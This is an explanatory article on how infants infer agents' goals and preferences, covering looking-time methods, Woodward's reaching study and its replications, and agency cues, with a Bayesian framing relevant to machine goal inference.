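# Infants' expectations about agents and machine goal inference

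## Goal inference and how infants' expectations are measured

Goal inference is using an agent's observed actions and situation to work out what it is trying to achieve. An agent is something whose motion is better explained by a goal than by outside forces, such as a person crossing a room, as opposed to a ball rolling down a ramp. Adults infer goals constantly and with little effort, as when they guess which jar a cook wants. Since the mid-1990s, many developmental psychologists have argued that babies do a simpler version of this before their first birthday. Artificial intelligence researchers want machines to infer goals too, because a system that helps people has to know what they want, which people often don't say.

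### Why behaviour does not fix the goal

When a person's hand moves left across a table towards a cup, they may want to drink. They may also want to wash the cup, move it away from a laptop, reach a biscuit behind it, or touch the left-hand edge of the table, where the cup stands. All of these goals would produce the same first half-second of movement. Watching for longer rules out some of them, since a person who grasps the handle is probably not reaching for the biscuit, but drinking and washing both begin with a grasp. No amount of watching can rule out the possibility that the person wanted to make exactly the movements they made. That goal fits any movement, so it doesn't help an observer predict what the person will do in future.

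Seeing a person repeat an action in the same situation does little to reveal their goal. If the person reaches for the cup on ten mornings, and the cup always stands on the left, then "wants the cup" and "wants to reach that spot" fit all ten mornings equally well. The two explanations predict different reaches only when the cup stands on the right.

An observer who infers a particular goal from an agent's behaviour must already favour some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Whatever causes this preference is the observer's inductive bias. It might be a rule present from the start, a habit from earlier experience, or a limit on which explanations the observer can represent.

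A suitable bias can make goal inference tractable in two senses. The first is statistical, meaning that a few observations narrow the possible goals enough to be useful. Suppose there are ten objects on a table, and each observation has two possible results. If the observer assumes that the person wants exactly one object, there are ten candidate goals, and four well-chosen observations can always identify the right one. If the person might be content with any of several objects, there are 1,023 possible sets, and guaranteeing an answer takes at least ten observations. If the observer wants the person's full ranking of the objects, there are 3,628,800 possibilities, and the minimum rises to 22. The narrowest assumption requires the fewest observations, but it rules out a person who would be happy with either of two mugs. The observer will conclude that such a person wants one particular mug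 and be wrong, perhaps confidently.

The other sense is computational, meaning that the observer can search the candidates in reasonable time. For each goal, the observer has to work out what a person with that goal would do and how probable that makes the action just seen. On a grid of 100 squares, a walker with four choices at each of 20 steps has more than a trillion possible sequences of moves. An observer who assumes the walker takes the shortest route can skip nearly all of them, because a standard shortest-path search processes each square only once.

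Comparing two possible goals can take little computation even when the data can't show which is right. "Wants the cup" and "wants that spot" are easy to compare, but ten mornings of watching someone reach for the cup won't distinguish them if the cup is always in the same spot. Other problems can take enormous computation even with only two possible goals. For example, to judge whether a chess player is trying to win or to lose without making it obvious, an observer has to work out which moves each goal would lead the player to make.

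### The argument for starting where infants start

Infants are relevant to machine goal inference because they seem to need little data. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) describe infants' starting knowledge as limited and abstract, but usable in whatever culture they grow up in. They contrast it with machine-learning systems that directly predict actions, such as the next click, without representing what the actions are for, and therefore adapt poorly to new situations. They suggest that machines "might need to start like adults do, from the same core abilities as ...".

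Set out in full, the case for giving machines an infant's assumptions has four premises:

1. Goal inference needs prior assumptions.
2. Infants have particular ones: that agents pursue objects, act efficiently and have preferences of their own.
3. Those assumptions fit the agents that machines will observe.
4. Machines do not readily acquire them from data alone.

The cup example shows that some assumptions are necessary but not which ones, so experiments are needed to find out what infants assume. Even if the experiments are sound, assumptions that work for a hand reaching for a toy might mislead an observer of adults who procrastinate, change their minds or make mistakes. The claim about what machines fail to learn is the most likely to go out of date, because newer machines may learn it. The argument does not require the assumptions to be innate, which has long been disputed, because a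 bias that babies acquire in their first months could be just as useful to a machine. Stojnić and colleagues also leave open whether engineers should build the abilities in or have machines learn them.

### How looking time measures an expectation

Babies cannot report what they expect, and at first they can barely act on it. The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants under eight or nine months typically do not search for an object they have watched someone hide, and concluded that they could not represent it as still existing. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) recount how later researchers suspected that limited motor skills kept infants from searching, and sought a test that required only watching. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues showed 5.5-month-olds a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, then put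 a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen made its full swing, as though no box were there, than when it stopped at the box, even though they had already watched the full swing many times.

That experiment became the model for violation of expectation, a method that compares infants' surprise at two outcomes. It begins with familiarisation trials, scenes from which the infant can form an expectation. Some experimenters show a fixed number of these trials. Others habituate the infant by repeating the scene until looking time falls to a preset level, often half its starting level. The experimenter then changes something and presents two test outcomes in turn, one that fits the expectation under study and one that violates it. Half the infants see the expected outcome first. A trial typically ends when the infant has looked away for two seconds or the time limit runs out.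 Experimenters measure surprise by subtracting the time the infant spends looking at the expected outcome from the time it spends looking at the unexpected one.

Infants also look longer at anything visually new, so a careful design makes the surprising outcome the more familiar one. In the drawbridge experiment, the surprising outcome showed the familiar movement, so infants drawn only to novelty should have looked longer at the other outcome. When experimenters cannot arrange the outcomes this way, they rely on control groups, who see much the same events without the feature that makes one of them surprising.

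A reliable difference in looking time shows that infants told the two outcomes apart. With good controls, it also suggests that they expected one more than the other. "Surprise" here is a technical term for detecting a violation. Babies rarely make a surprised face in these experiments and are more likely to go still and sober. Longer looking also doesn't mean that the expectation is correct. Margoni and colleagues describe 2.5-month-olds who seem to expect anything behind a screen to be hidden, and who therefore react to an ordinary event, an object showing through a low window in the screen. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* classes looking time as a post-hoc measure, and a long look after an outcome doesn't show whether the infant predicted anything beforehand. Equal looking is even harder to interpret, because the infant may have no expectation or may have missed the detail that made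 the outcome a violation.

The method can also test software, with prediction error in place of looking time. Stojnić and colleagues used it in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animated grid-world tests of how infants and models reason about agents.

### Woodward's reaching study

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published a set of experiments that tested babies on a problem much like the cup problem. An infant faced a small stage with two toys on it, a bear and a ball. A hand came in from the right, grasped one of them and stayed there. The hand repeated the same reach, to the same toy in the same place, until the infant habituated or had seen 14 trials. Like the observer after ten mornings, the infant had now seen reaches that fitted a goal of getting that toy and a goal of getting to that place equally well. Then the experimenter swapped the toys.

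| Test event after the swap | Path of the arm | Toy in the hand | Fits "goes to that place" | Fits "wants that toy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object, old location | Familiar | New | Yes | No |
| Old object, new location | New | Familiar | No | Yes |

Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand followed its old path and grasped the new toy than when it took a new path to the old toy. If they had remembered the reach mainly as a movement through space, they should have looked longer at the new path. Six-month-olds gave the same result, and five-month-olds a weaker version of it. Five months seems to be about the lower limit for the standard procedure, since *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) reports more mixed findings with younger infants.

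Woodward also ran the experiment without a person. Some nine-month-olds saw a rod, roughly the size of the arm, touch the toy. They did not show the pattern, although the toys and the swap were the same. This counts against the idea that babies just remember whichever toy something touches. But a rod cannot grasp, so in another experiment six-month-olds watched an inanimate device with finger-like digits close on the toy. They did not show the pattern either, though infants of the same age who watched a human hand did. A further experiment showed that the effect did not arise because the hand covered part of the toy and changed how it looked.

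These controls don't rule out a simpler reading, that babies attend closely to whatever a hand grasps and look longer when that thing changes, without considering what the person wants. Margoni and colleagues respond by citing later experiments by Luo and Baillargeon, who removed the second toy during habituation or hid it from the person reaching. Infants then looked equally at the two test events. The hand had grasped the first toy just as before, so if infants were only remembering the grasped toy, the usual difference should have appeared. They seem to have needed evidence of a choice. This is a good reply, but it relies on a finding of equal looking. Margoni and colleagues also say openly that their review is not neutral, and one of them ran the experiments.

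### How far to trust the looking times

As the table shows, Woodward's study never presented the new toy at the new location or the old toy at the old one. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, tested these missing combinations along with the original ones in 30 nine-month-olds. They used video, started the hand midway between the toys, and showed each of the four test events once. If infants care about the target, they should look longer at the new toy wherever it stands, but neither the toy nor the path reliably affected looking time. With five slow habituators left out, average looking times for the four events ranged only from 5.3 to 5.8 seconds. When the hand took its familiar path, the infants looked more at the familiar location, whichever toy was there. The team also measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, and gave the data to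 seven groups of analysts. Two groups found nothing significant, and the other five disagreed about the pattern.

This null result is weaker than it looks. The analysis excluded another 32 infants, mostly because they cried or did not finish the experiment. The change in the hand's starting position may also have affected the result. And 30 infants is a small sample for effects of the usual size in this field. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) put the average difference between unexpected and expected outcomes at 0.29 standard deviations. An experimenter would need more than 90 infants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a paired difference that small. Small samples are also a problem for the positive findings, since the studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled had about 25 infants each.

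Pooling studies helps compensate for small samples, and the pooled results support the looking-time method. Across 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months, babies looked about 2.1 seconds (roughly a quarter) longer at unexpected outcomes. They looked longer at the unexpected outcome in 62 of the 76 studies. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, gave conflicting results. The most severe correction reduced the effect to 0.17 standard deviations but did not eliminate it.

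Kunin and colleagues also asked whether infants' apparent surprise might just be a response to visual novelty. In the same experiments, they measured the response to novelty as the increase in looking from the last familiarisation trial to the expected outcome. If one process produced both effects, the same factors should strengthen both. But infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly only to visual novelty, while younger infants reacted more strongly only to unexpected events. This is fairly strong evidence for two processes. It supports the method in general more than any one expectation, because the pooled studies include both falling objects and reaching hands.

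Psychologists still disagree about whether to keep using the method. Paulus (2022) argues that they should stop, while Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. Given the pooled results, abandoning it altogether looks hard to justify. Woodward's finding is less secure than the method, because other measures do not always support it. Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported that 11-month-olds look ahead to the familiar toy before the hand arrives, even after the toys swap places. But *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer et al., 2019), which repeated the test in several laboratories, found that infants anticipated the hand's path and not its goal.

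Infants' expectations may also be real but consist of something simpler than an idea of goals. Sirois and colleagues point to a computer model by Gumbsch and colleagues that learns statistical regularities in events. The model learns to direct its gaze much as a goal-anticipating infant would, although its designers built in no mechanism for goals. If infants learn in the same way, the looking-time findings still hold, but it is harder to defend the premise that machines cannot readily learn these expectations from data.

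## Which things infants treat as agents

Woodward's nine-month-olds looked longer when a hand switched to a new toy, but not when a rod did. Something about the hand led them to treat the reach as aimed at a toy. *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) sorts the possible cues into three kinds: human features such as eyes and hands, signs that a thing moves itself, and signs that it adjusts its movement to circumstances while reaching the same end. To test these cues separately, experimenters show infants unfamiliar things, such as boxes, furry blobs and circles on a screen, and add or remove one cue at a time.

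### Self-propelled motion

Di Giorgio and colleagues found that newborns prefer to look at simple shapes that move by themselves or change speed (reviewed in *When shapes are more than shapes*). Chicks with no relevant experience similarly preferred a red ball that sped up and slowed down to one that crossed the screen at constant speed, in a study described in *Newborns' sensitivity to speed changes as a building block for animacy perception*. But a preference for watching a moving shape doesn't show that an infant expects it to have a goal.

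By five months, infants have different physical expectations for things that move by themselves. Luo and colleagues showed five-month-olds a box that either moved by itself or moved only when a hand pushed it. According to *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, infants accepted it when the self-moving box reversed direction, stayed still when hit, or hung in mid-air, but were surprised when the hand-pushed box did the same. Attributing an internal source of energy to the self-moving box, without any goal, would explain these reactions.

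Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, tested directly whether infants attribute goals to a box, also at five months. As Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe the design in *Psychological reasoning in infancy*, infants first watched the box move back and forth on an empty stage. Two objects then appeared, and the box repeatedly went to one of them and rested against it. In the test, infants looked longer when the box went to the other object, as Woodward's infants did with a hand. The effect disappeared when the box had a long handle that stuck out through the side wall, so that someone out of sight might have been pushing it.

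Other experiments suggest that self-propulsion is not enough for infants to treat an object as an agent, although the box result seems to show that it is. Shimizu and Johnson showed 12-month-olds a green, fuzzy oval that moved by itself to one of two objects, and the infants looked equally at the two test events. Baillargeon and colleagues attribute the difference to the box changing its behaviour when the objects appeared, whereas the oval repeated one movement. They proposed this a decade after the box experiment, knowing both results, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. The oval result shows that infants may not attribute a goal to an object on the basis of self-propulsion alone, even at an age when they readily attribute goals.

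### Responding to others

*Whose gaze will infants follow?* (Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 1998) tested whether infants treat an object as an agent when it responds to them, as people do and most objects don't. Each 12-month-old sat facing a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. For some infants, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it produced the same number of beeps and flashes at the same rate, but unrelated to anything they did. The object had a face in some conditions and not in others. After a minute it turned 45 degrees to one side, and the experimenters recorded whether the infants looked the same way.

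| What the infant faced | Looks in the direction of the turn, minus looks the other way | Reliably above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who responded | 1.62 | Yes |
| Object with a face that responded | 1.54 | Yes |
| Object without a face that responded | 1.35 | Yes |
| Object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 | Yes |
| Object without a face that did not respond | −0.46 | No |

Either a face or responsiveness was enough, and having both added little. The object in the bottom row also beeped and turned by itself, so self-generated movement was not enough here either. Infants might follow a turn without attributing a goal, simply because turns often lead to something interesting. But Shimizu and Johnson got a similar result with a test of goals. When the green oval first beeped after each thing an experimenter said, as if in conversation, 12-month-olds did expect it to keep approaching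 the same object.

Watching an object take turns with another person is weaker evidence that it is an agent than taking turns with it oneself. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) had infants of 12 to 13 months watch an experimenter interact with a faceless furry object. The object's beeps followed his actions with the same timing in every interactive condition. When he talked and smiled at it, infants later looked longer in the direction it turned than in the other direction, by 2.6 seconds over four trials in one experiment and 2.1 in another. When he knocked two sticks together with a blank expression, the difference was close to zero, even if he stared at the object throughout. When he clapped his hands playfully, the difference was about two seconds, but it was not significant under two other ways of scoring the looks. Infants seem to need an exchange they can recognise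 as social, at least when they are only watching.

### Varied routes to one end

Kamewari and colleagues showed 6.5-month-olds a person, a humanoid robot or a box going round an obstacle to reach a target, then removed the obstacle. An infant who thinks the goal is to reach the target should look longer at the old detour than at a straight path. The infants did so for the person and the robot but not for the box. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, repeated the box condition but had the box go sometimes round the left side of the obstacle and sometimes round the right. Infants of the same age then treated its movement as goal-directed. Csibra concluded that variability is the most important behavioural cue to a goal-directed agent.

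Biro and Leslie (2007) adapted Woodward's design so that a rod poked one of two toys, and tested infants of 6, 9 and 12 months. The older infants attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and its poke had a noticeable effect on the toy. Six-month-olds also needed to see the rod approach from several directions. Robson and Kuhlmeier cite a later study in which even three-month-olds attributed a goal when they saw varied approaches.

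Varied behavior helps infants see an object as an agent only if the behavior leads to the same outcome each time. In Beier and Carey's control condition, the object made varied beeps while the experimenter sat silent, and infants did not look in the direction it turned.

### Faces, fur and hands

Infants attributed a goal to the humanoid robot but not to the box, although both took a single fixed route, so appearance can make up for uninformative behaviour. Baillargeon and colleagues argue that infants learn what agents look like. This is useful because judging behaviour takes time and most of the agents a baby meets have faces, fur or hands. Biro and colleagues point to training studies that support this idea. In these studies, infants first saw a particular appearance paired with behaviour that indicated a goal, and later attributed a goal based on the appearance alone.

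Infants do not always treat a hand's movement as goal-directed, though. Woodward found that infants did not treat the back of a hand dropping onto a toy as aimed at that toy. When Király and colleagues had the same odd movement carry the toy to a new place, six-month-olds did treat it as aimed at the toy. Seeing a hand therefore helps infants attribute a goal, but the effect of the movement can matter more.

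### Is agency read from cues or from efficiency?

Psychologists disagree about what these findings show about how infants reason. On one view, an infant first uses cues to classify a thing, and only then infers its goal. Meltzoff, and Woodward in her early work, proposed that the relevant category is humans. The five-month-olds who attributed a goal to a box are strong evidence against that. Leslie and Premack proposed a broader category, things that move themselves.

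Gergely and Csibra argue that infants can attribute a goal to something without first deciding that it is an agent. On this account, which they call the teleological stance, infants look for an end state that would make the movement efficient, given the obstacles in the way, and treat that end state as the goal. Csibra and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, tested this with an animated ball that flew in from off screen, so infants couldn't tell what had set it moving. The ball followed an arc like that of a thrown ball, just cleared a barrier whose height varied between trials, and always landed beside the same target. Once the barrier was gone, infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the old arc than at a straight path. In a control condition, the barrier hung in the air and left the straight path open. The height of the arc still varied with the height of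 the barrier, but the arc was no longer efficient, and infants formed no expectation about the ball's path.

Biro and colleagues then had another circle roll in and knock the ball into the air, making it obvious that the ball did not move itself. The 42 twelve-month-olds still looked longer at the needless arc. Huang, He and Chiang (2025) got a similar result in *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*. Their 48 infants tracked which toy a jumping circle went to, whether the circle launched itself or a rod launched it.

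These results make it hard to argue that one-year-olds need to see self-propulsion to attribute a goal. But they don't quite show that infants attributed the goal to the launched object, because infants may have attributed it to the launcher. When a person throws a ball over a wall, the goal is the person's, yet the ball's path should still become flatter once the wall is removed.

Csibra's own box experiment is a bigger problem for the efficiency account. The box took an efficient route, going round an obstacle on the same side every time, but 6.5-month-olds did not treat it as goal-directed. Baillargeon and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They propose that infants look for evidence that a thing controls its own actions, either by responding purposefully to a change or by choosing between targets or routes. This account fits the findings on the fixed route and the handle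 on the box. It fits the launched ball less well, unless infants attribute the ball's action to the launcher. The youngest infants seem to need several kinds of evidence together, while one-year-olds need less. No single cue is necessary across all the experiments.

### Forces or a goal: comparing two explanations

An observer explains and predicts something's motion differently depending on whether they treat it as an agent. If they attribute the motion to forces, they should expect it to continue until something stops it, but if they attribute it to a goal, they should expect the agent to change course when the situation changes. A machine that infers goals also has to decide which things are agents, unless a person labels them.

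Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, expresses the decision as a comparison of two hypotheses:

P(agent | motion) / P(object | motion) = [P(motion | agent) / P(motion | object)] × [P(agent) / P(object)]

The last term is how likely the thing seemed to be an agent beforehand. The term before it compares how well each hypothesis predicted the motion. An agent might have any of many goals, so its prediction is an average over them:

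P(motion | agent) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(motion | goal)

Suppose an observer watches a ball fly over a barrier six times, and the barrier may be low, medium or high each time. If the ball is a passive object, its arc is unrelated to the barrier and matches the barrier's height one time in three. If the ball is an agent, the observer considers ten goals equally likely, and only "reach the target" predicts a matching arc, with probability 0.9 on each flight. The probability of six matches is about 0.0014 if the ball is an object and 0.053 if it is an agent, a ratio of about 39. If the observer initially thought the ball was ten times as likely to be an object as an agent, six matches would shift the odds to nearly four to one in favour of an agent.

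Now suppose the ball rolls six times along a straight, empty path. Physics and the one goal that fits both predict each roll with a probability of, say, 0.9, so repetition can't separate the hypotheses. The agent hypothesis stays at a tenfold disadvantage because nine of its ten goals predicted something else. Repetition also doesn't help much when a thing always makes the same detour, because "it repeats whatever it did before" predicts each later trip about as well as a goal does.

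In such ambiguous cases the judgement depends on the starting odds, which self-propulsion and faces could shift. Biro and colleagues tested this with 83 twelve-month-olds, who watched a ball roll straight to a target after another ball touched it. For half the infants the ball moved at once, as if pushed, and for the others it waited half a second, as if it started by itself. The infants then saw the ball jump over a new barrier, bump into it, or hop when there was no barrier. Those who had seen the delay looked longest at the pointless hop, which suggests they had formed some expectation about the ball's behaviour. The others looked about equally at all three.

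Neither group fit the two hypotheses neatly. Infants who saw a push should have expected a bump but didn't, and those who saw the delay should have found the bump surprising but didn't. Biro and colleagues suggest that the infants had two goals in mind for the agent, reaching the target and getting away from the ball that touched it. As support, they report a correlation of 0.825 between how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump and how much longer the infant looked at the hop than at the bump. But both measures include the time spent looking at the hop, so they would correlate at about 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable.

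### A ball, a thermostat and a remote-controlled toy

A ball rolling downhill always ends at the bottom, wherever it starts. Gravity and a goal of reaching the bottom both explain this. Putting a wall across the slope distinguishes the two explanations, because the ball will stop against the wall even when a short trip uphill would take it around the end. Direction of motion is also a quick clue to whether something is an agent. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* reports that adults see a shape moving down as less animate than one moving up, which makes sense if rising takes internal energy and falling doesn't.

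A thermostat is harder to classify because it responds to its surroundings and brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. We can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. But if someone holds an ice pack against the sensor, the heating stays on and the room overheats, which we could predict from the wiring but not from the goal. Two hypotheses are also too few, because a mechanism such as a thermostat can have its own power supply without being an agent in the richer sense that applies to people. Infants seem to draw a distinction like this. In a study by Setoh and colleagues, eight-month-olds reacted when an object turned out to be hollow, but only if it had both moved itself and behaved like an agent.

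Different cues can point to different objects in the same scene. Biro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which one disc chased another around a screen. The fleeing disc moved unpredictably, which suggests self-propulsion. The chaser adjusted its path to follow the other disc, which suggests a goal, although a heat-seeking missile also adjusts its path to follow its target.

An observer watching a remote-controlled car can identify the right goal but attribute it to the wrong agent. The car steers round chairs to reach the kitchen because a child with a controller wants it there, so the goal lasts only while the child stays. Infants sometimes look for a cause outside the moving object. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, cites evidence that infants of 7 to 10 months who see an inert object fly out from behind a screen expect to find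 a hand there. The handle on Luo and Baillargeon's box gave infants a similar reason to doubt that the box was moving itself, but they cannot see a radio signal, so the car gives them no such reason.

### The cost of a low threshold

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed. Most viewers described it as a connected story about human beings, according to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*. People seem to describe objects as agents even when they know the objects are not. Johnson and colleagues report that adults who watched the furry object respond gave explanations such as "It turned because it was looking around the room."

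A low threshold for detecting agents can be sensible when missing one is much worse than a false alarm. If failing to notice a predator in the branches is 19 times as bad as fleeing from the wind, fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator exceeds one in 20. Close to that threshold, about 19 alarms in 20 will be false. Further observation can correct many of them with little effort, if the observer keeps checking whether forces would have predicted the motion just as well. It can also correct the opposite mistake. Biro and colleagues give the example of a "twig" that drops from a tree and scurries into a hole, after which people stop treating it as wood.

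That check fails when the observer chooses a goal after seeing the motion and forgets the alternatives. One of a thousand possible goals may fit a triangle's path perfectly, but if all were equally likely beforehand, that goal should add only a thousandth of its fit to the support for the agent hypothesis. An observer who skips this discount will find agents far too often. Heider and Simmel's viewers had some basis for what they saw, because people designed the film and a chase may be a good description of what they drew. If the viewers took the story literally, their mistake was to attribute goals to the triangles themselves. This is harmless when watching a film, but a machine that made the same mistake could try to help an object that has no goals.

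## Goals aimed at objects and preferences that belong to one agent

An observer who decides that something is an agent still doesn't know what it wants, whether it will want the same thing tomorrow, or whether other agents want it too. Psychologists often use "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably when describing what Woodward's infants understand, but the two lead to different predictions, and both differ from a habit of going to a particular place.

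### Goal, preference and habit

In the narrow sense, a goal is the outcome an agent is working towards in the current episode. A preference is a lasting tendency to choose one thing over another when both are available. A habit of going to a place is a tendency to repeat a route or movement, whatever is at the end.

An agent's goal can differ from her preference. A guest who prefers coffee may pour herself tea because her host has nothing else, and an observer who concludes that she prefers tea will order her the wrong drink in a café. Preferences also differ from habits. If a supermarket rearranges its shelves, a shopper who prefers one brand of coffee will look for it, but one who bought it only out of habit will pick up whatever is now in the old spot. A habit can also conflict with a goal, as when a driver who sets out to buy food on a Saturday absent-mindedly turns towards the office.

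Swapping the toys' positions, as Woodward did, can show that infants expect more than a habit of reaching to one spot. But it doesn't show whether they think the person wants the bear just now or likes bears better than balls in general.

### The object or the place

By six months, infants in most looking-time studies expect a hand to keep reaching for the same toy after the toy moves. Three-month-olds usually look equally at the two outcomes, and many psychologists concluded that babies who cannot yet reach don't see a reach as having a goal. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, proposed that three-month-olds do see a goal but are unsure whether it is the toy or the spot. If so, equal looking is a reasonable response to Woodward's test, because the reaches are consistent with either goal.

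They tested this in preregistered experiments, with the methods and planned analyses published in advance. An actor reached out and touched a toy, a bell sounded and the toys changed colour. They varied whether the earlier reaches had consistently been for the same toy, to the same place or both.

| Reaches during habituation | Looking when the actor switched toys but kept to the old place | Looking when the actor switched places |
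|---|---|---|
| Same toy, same place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Same toy, two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Two toys, same place | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Two toys, same place; actor changed seats before the test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |

The infants learned whichever goal the evidence supported. Because the actor in the bottom row had changed seats, every test reach took a new path, so these infants had learned the place and not just the movement. Infants formed no expectation about the goal when the actor's hand fell limply onto a toy, even though the toys still changed colour. This suggests they were not just noticing which feature of the scene stayed constant, which could explain all the other results. Each experiment had only 20 to 24 infants, and the difference between the top two rows barely reached significance.

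An expectation that reaches are for objects may therefore develop between three and six months. Even after six months, whether infants show it reliably depends on how psychologists measure it. Sirois and colleagues, whose own replication failed, list successful looking-time versions in which the agent pointed, poked or lifted instead of grasping. Tests of where infants look before the hand arrives have been less successful. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* reports five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, in which the researchers changed a cartoon fish step by step into a filmed hand to find out which detail had made Cannon and Woodward's study succeed. None of the changes reproduced that study's result, and across the experiments infants looked ahead to the old location 311 times and to the old object 189 times.

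In the closest replication of the original study, 66 looks went to the old location and 44 to the object. That count treats several looks from one infant as independent, and the difference was not significant when the team compared each infant's overall rates. The study therefore failed to show that infants anticipate the object, but it isn't strong evidence that they anticipate the place. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward found that 15-month-olds took longer to start looking towards the object than towards the old location. Infants may look at the familiar spot by default and need extra time to take the goal into account. If so, they would be better at judging a reach they have just seen than at predicting the next one.

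Yuen and Hamlin (2025), in *Exploring 3- and 11-month-olds' understanding of social versus nonsocial goals*, suggested that replications might fail because infants reason about goals mainly in social situations. They ran two preregistered studies, using looking times at three months and anticipatory looks at 11 months. In preliminary results, 52 three-month-olds seemed to attribute a goal of reaching a location only in the social condition, while 36 eleven-month-olds seemed to do so only in the nonsocial condition. Social content did not lead either group to attribute the expected object goals, and the reversal between ages has no obvious explanation. Because the samples are still incomplete, these results justify caution more than any conclusion about social goals.

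### Which objects, and whose preference

An observer who expects someone to pursue "that object" must decide what counts as the same object. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, asked whether 12-month-olds interpret a reach as aimed at one particular object or at any object of its kind. When the choice was between two different trucks, infants did not expect the person to keep reaching for the original one, perhaps because they assumed that either truck would satisfy the person.

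Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, found that 13-month-olds also extend a preference to a new object of the same shape. Thirty infants watched an actor pick up one of two unfamiliar objects and say, in Mandarin, that he or she liked it. Both objects then changed colour and swapped places. The infants looked for 27.9 seconds in total when the actor chose the other shape, and 15.2 seconds when the actor chose the shape he or she had liked. In another experiment, the actor asked infants to find the favourite when both colours were present, and they looked longer at the original, which suggests that the infants in the first experiment had not simply missed the change of colour.

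The same infants had no such expectation about a second actor, and looked at the two choices for similar times (13.7 and 14.7 seconds). Tiredness doesn't explain this result. Their attention had already dropped by the time they saw the second actor, but when the original actor came back, they again looked twice as long at the changed preference, even though they were looking less overall than before.

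Buresh and Woodward had reported the basic result in 2007, also with 13-month-olds. One actor repeatedly chose the same object, and then either that actor or a different one made the test choices. Infants looked longer at a new choice only when the actor was the same. According to *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, the infants met both actors at the start, so the second was not a complete stranger at the test. Henderson and Woodward found that nine-month-olds also keep one person's preference separate from another's.

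These findings show that infants don't assume two people want the same thing, but understanding that two people want different things is a stronger ability. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) tested this ability by having an adult act delighted by one food and disgusted by another, then ask the child for food. Eighteen-month-olds gave her the food she had liked, even when it was broccoli and they preferred crackers. Fourteen-month-olds tended to give her crackers either way. One-year-olds may therefore have no expectation about a new person's tastes but still fall back on their own when they have to act.

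Infants sometimes expect one person's preference to be shared by someone else. Egyed, Király and Gergely found this when the person addressed the infants as if teaching them before showing a liking for an object. The infants may have taken this to mean that the object is good, rather than that the person liked it.

### Do infants need to see a choice?

In Luo and Baillargeon's study, infants expected a self-moving box to keep approaching the object it had chosen over another. When the box had approached that object with nothing else on the stage, infants looked equally long whether it then approached the same object or a new one. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* describes this as the typical result for actions on a lone object. Luo and Baillargeon proposed that the infants did attribute a goal to the box but had no evidence of a preference, so they could not tell what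 it would do once it had an alternative.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, objected that this would make goals almost useless for prediction, because new options appear all the time. If one person is chasing another and they run into a crowd, we expect the chase to continue without knowing how the chaser feels about everyone in the crowd. Hernik and Southgate suspected that infants had not attributed a goal to the box at all. A direct approach to a lone object gives little evidence of a goal, while approaching one object and ignoring another gives better evidence because it is selective.

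To test this, they showed infants a different sign of a goal, without a choice between objects. A red block approached a single object four times. For some infants, a wall stood in the direct path and the block went around it, taking a wider detour when the wall was wider. Others saw the block follow the same paths with no wall, or with a wall too short to make the detour necessary. The familiar object then moved to the other side, and a new object took its place. Each group had 16 nine-month-olds.

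| What infants saw beforehand | Looking when the block went to the new object | Looking when it went to the old object | Infants who looked longer at the new object being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary detour | 10.8 s | 7.4 s | 12 of 16 |
| Same detour, no wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s | 7 of 16 |
| Same detour, short wall | 7.6 s | 9.7 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the infants who saw a necessary detour reliably looked longer when the block changed its target. They expected it to persist although they had no evidence of its attitude toward the new object. If infants had seen the block as choosing the object over the wall, those who saw the short wall should have looked longer too. Biró and colleagues found a similar effect when an agent had to open a container to get a lone object. Infants also expect an agent who has chosen one object over another to prefer it to a third object that they have never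 seen the agent reject.

This experiment had 16 infants in a group and found a moderate effect, so it needs a large replication. If the result holds up, it refutes the claim that infants must know an agent's preference before they expect it to persist. It doesn't establish Hernik and Southgate's explanation, that infants see no goal in a direct approach. Luo and Choi, and separately Kuhlmeier and Robson, replied that infants might see a goal in every condition but expect it to last only when they have extra evidence. On Luo and Choi's account, the detour showed that the block went to some trouble for the object and so must have liked it.

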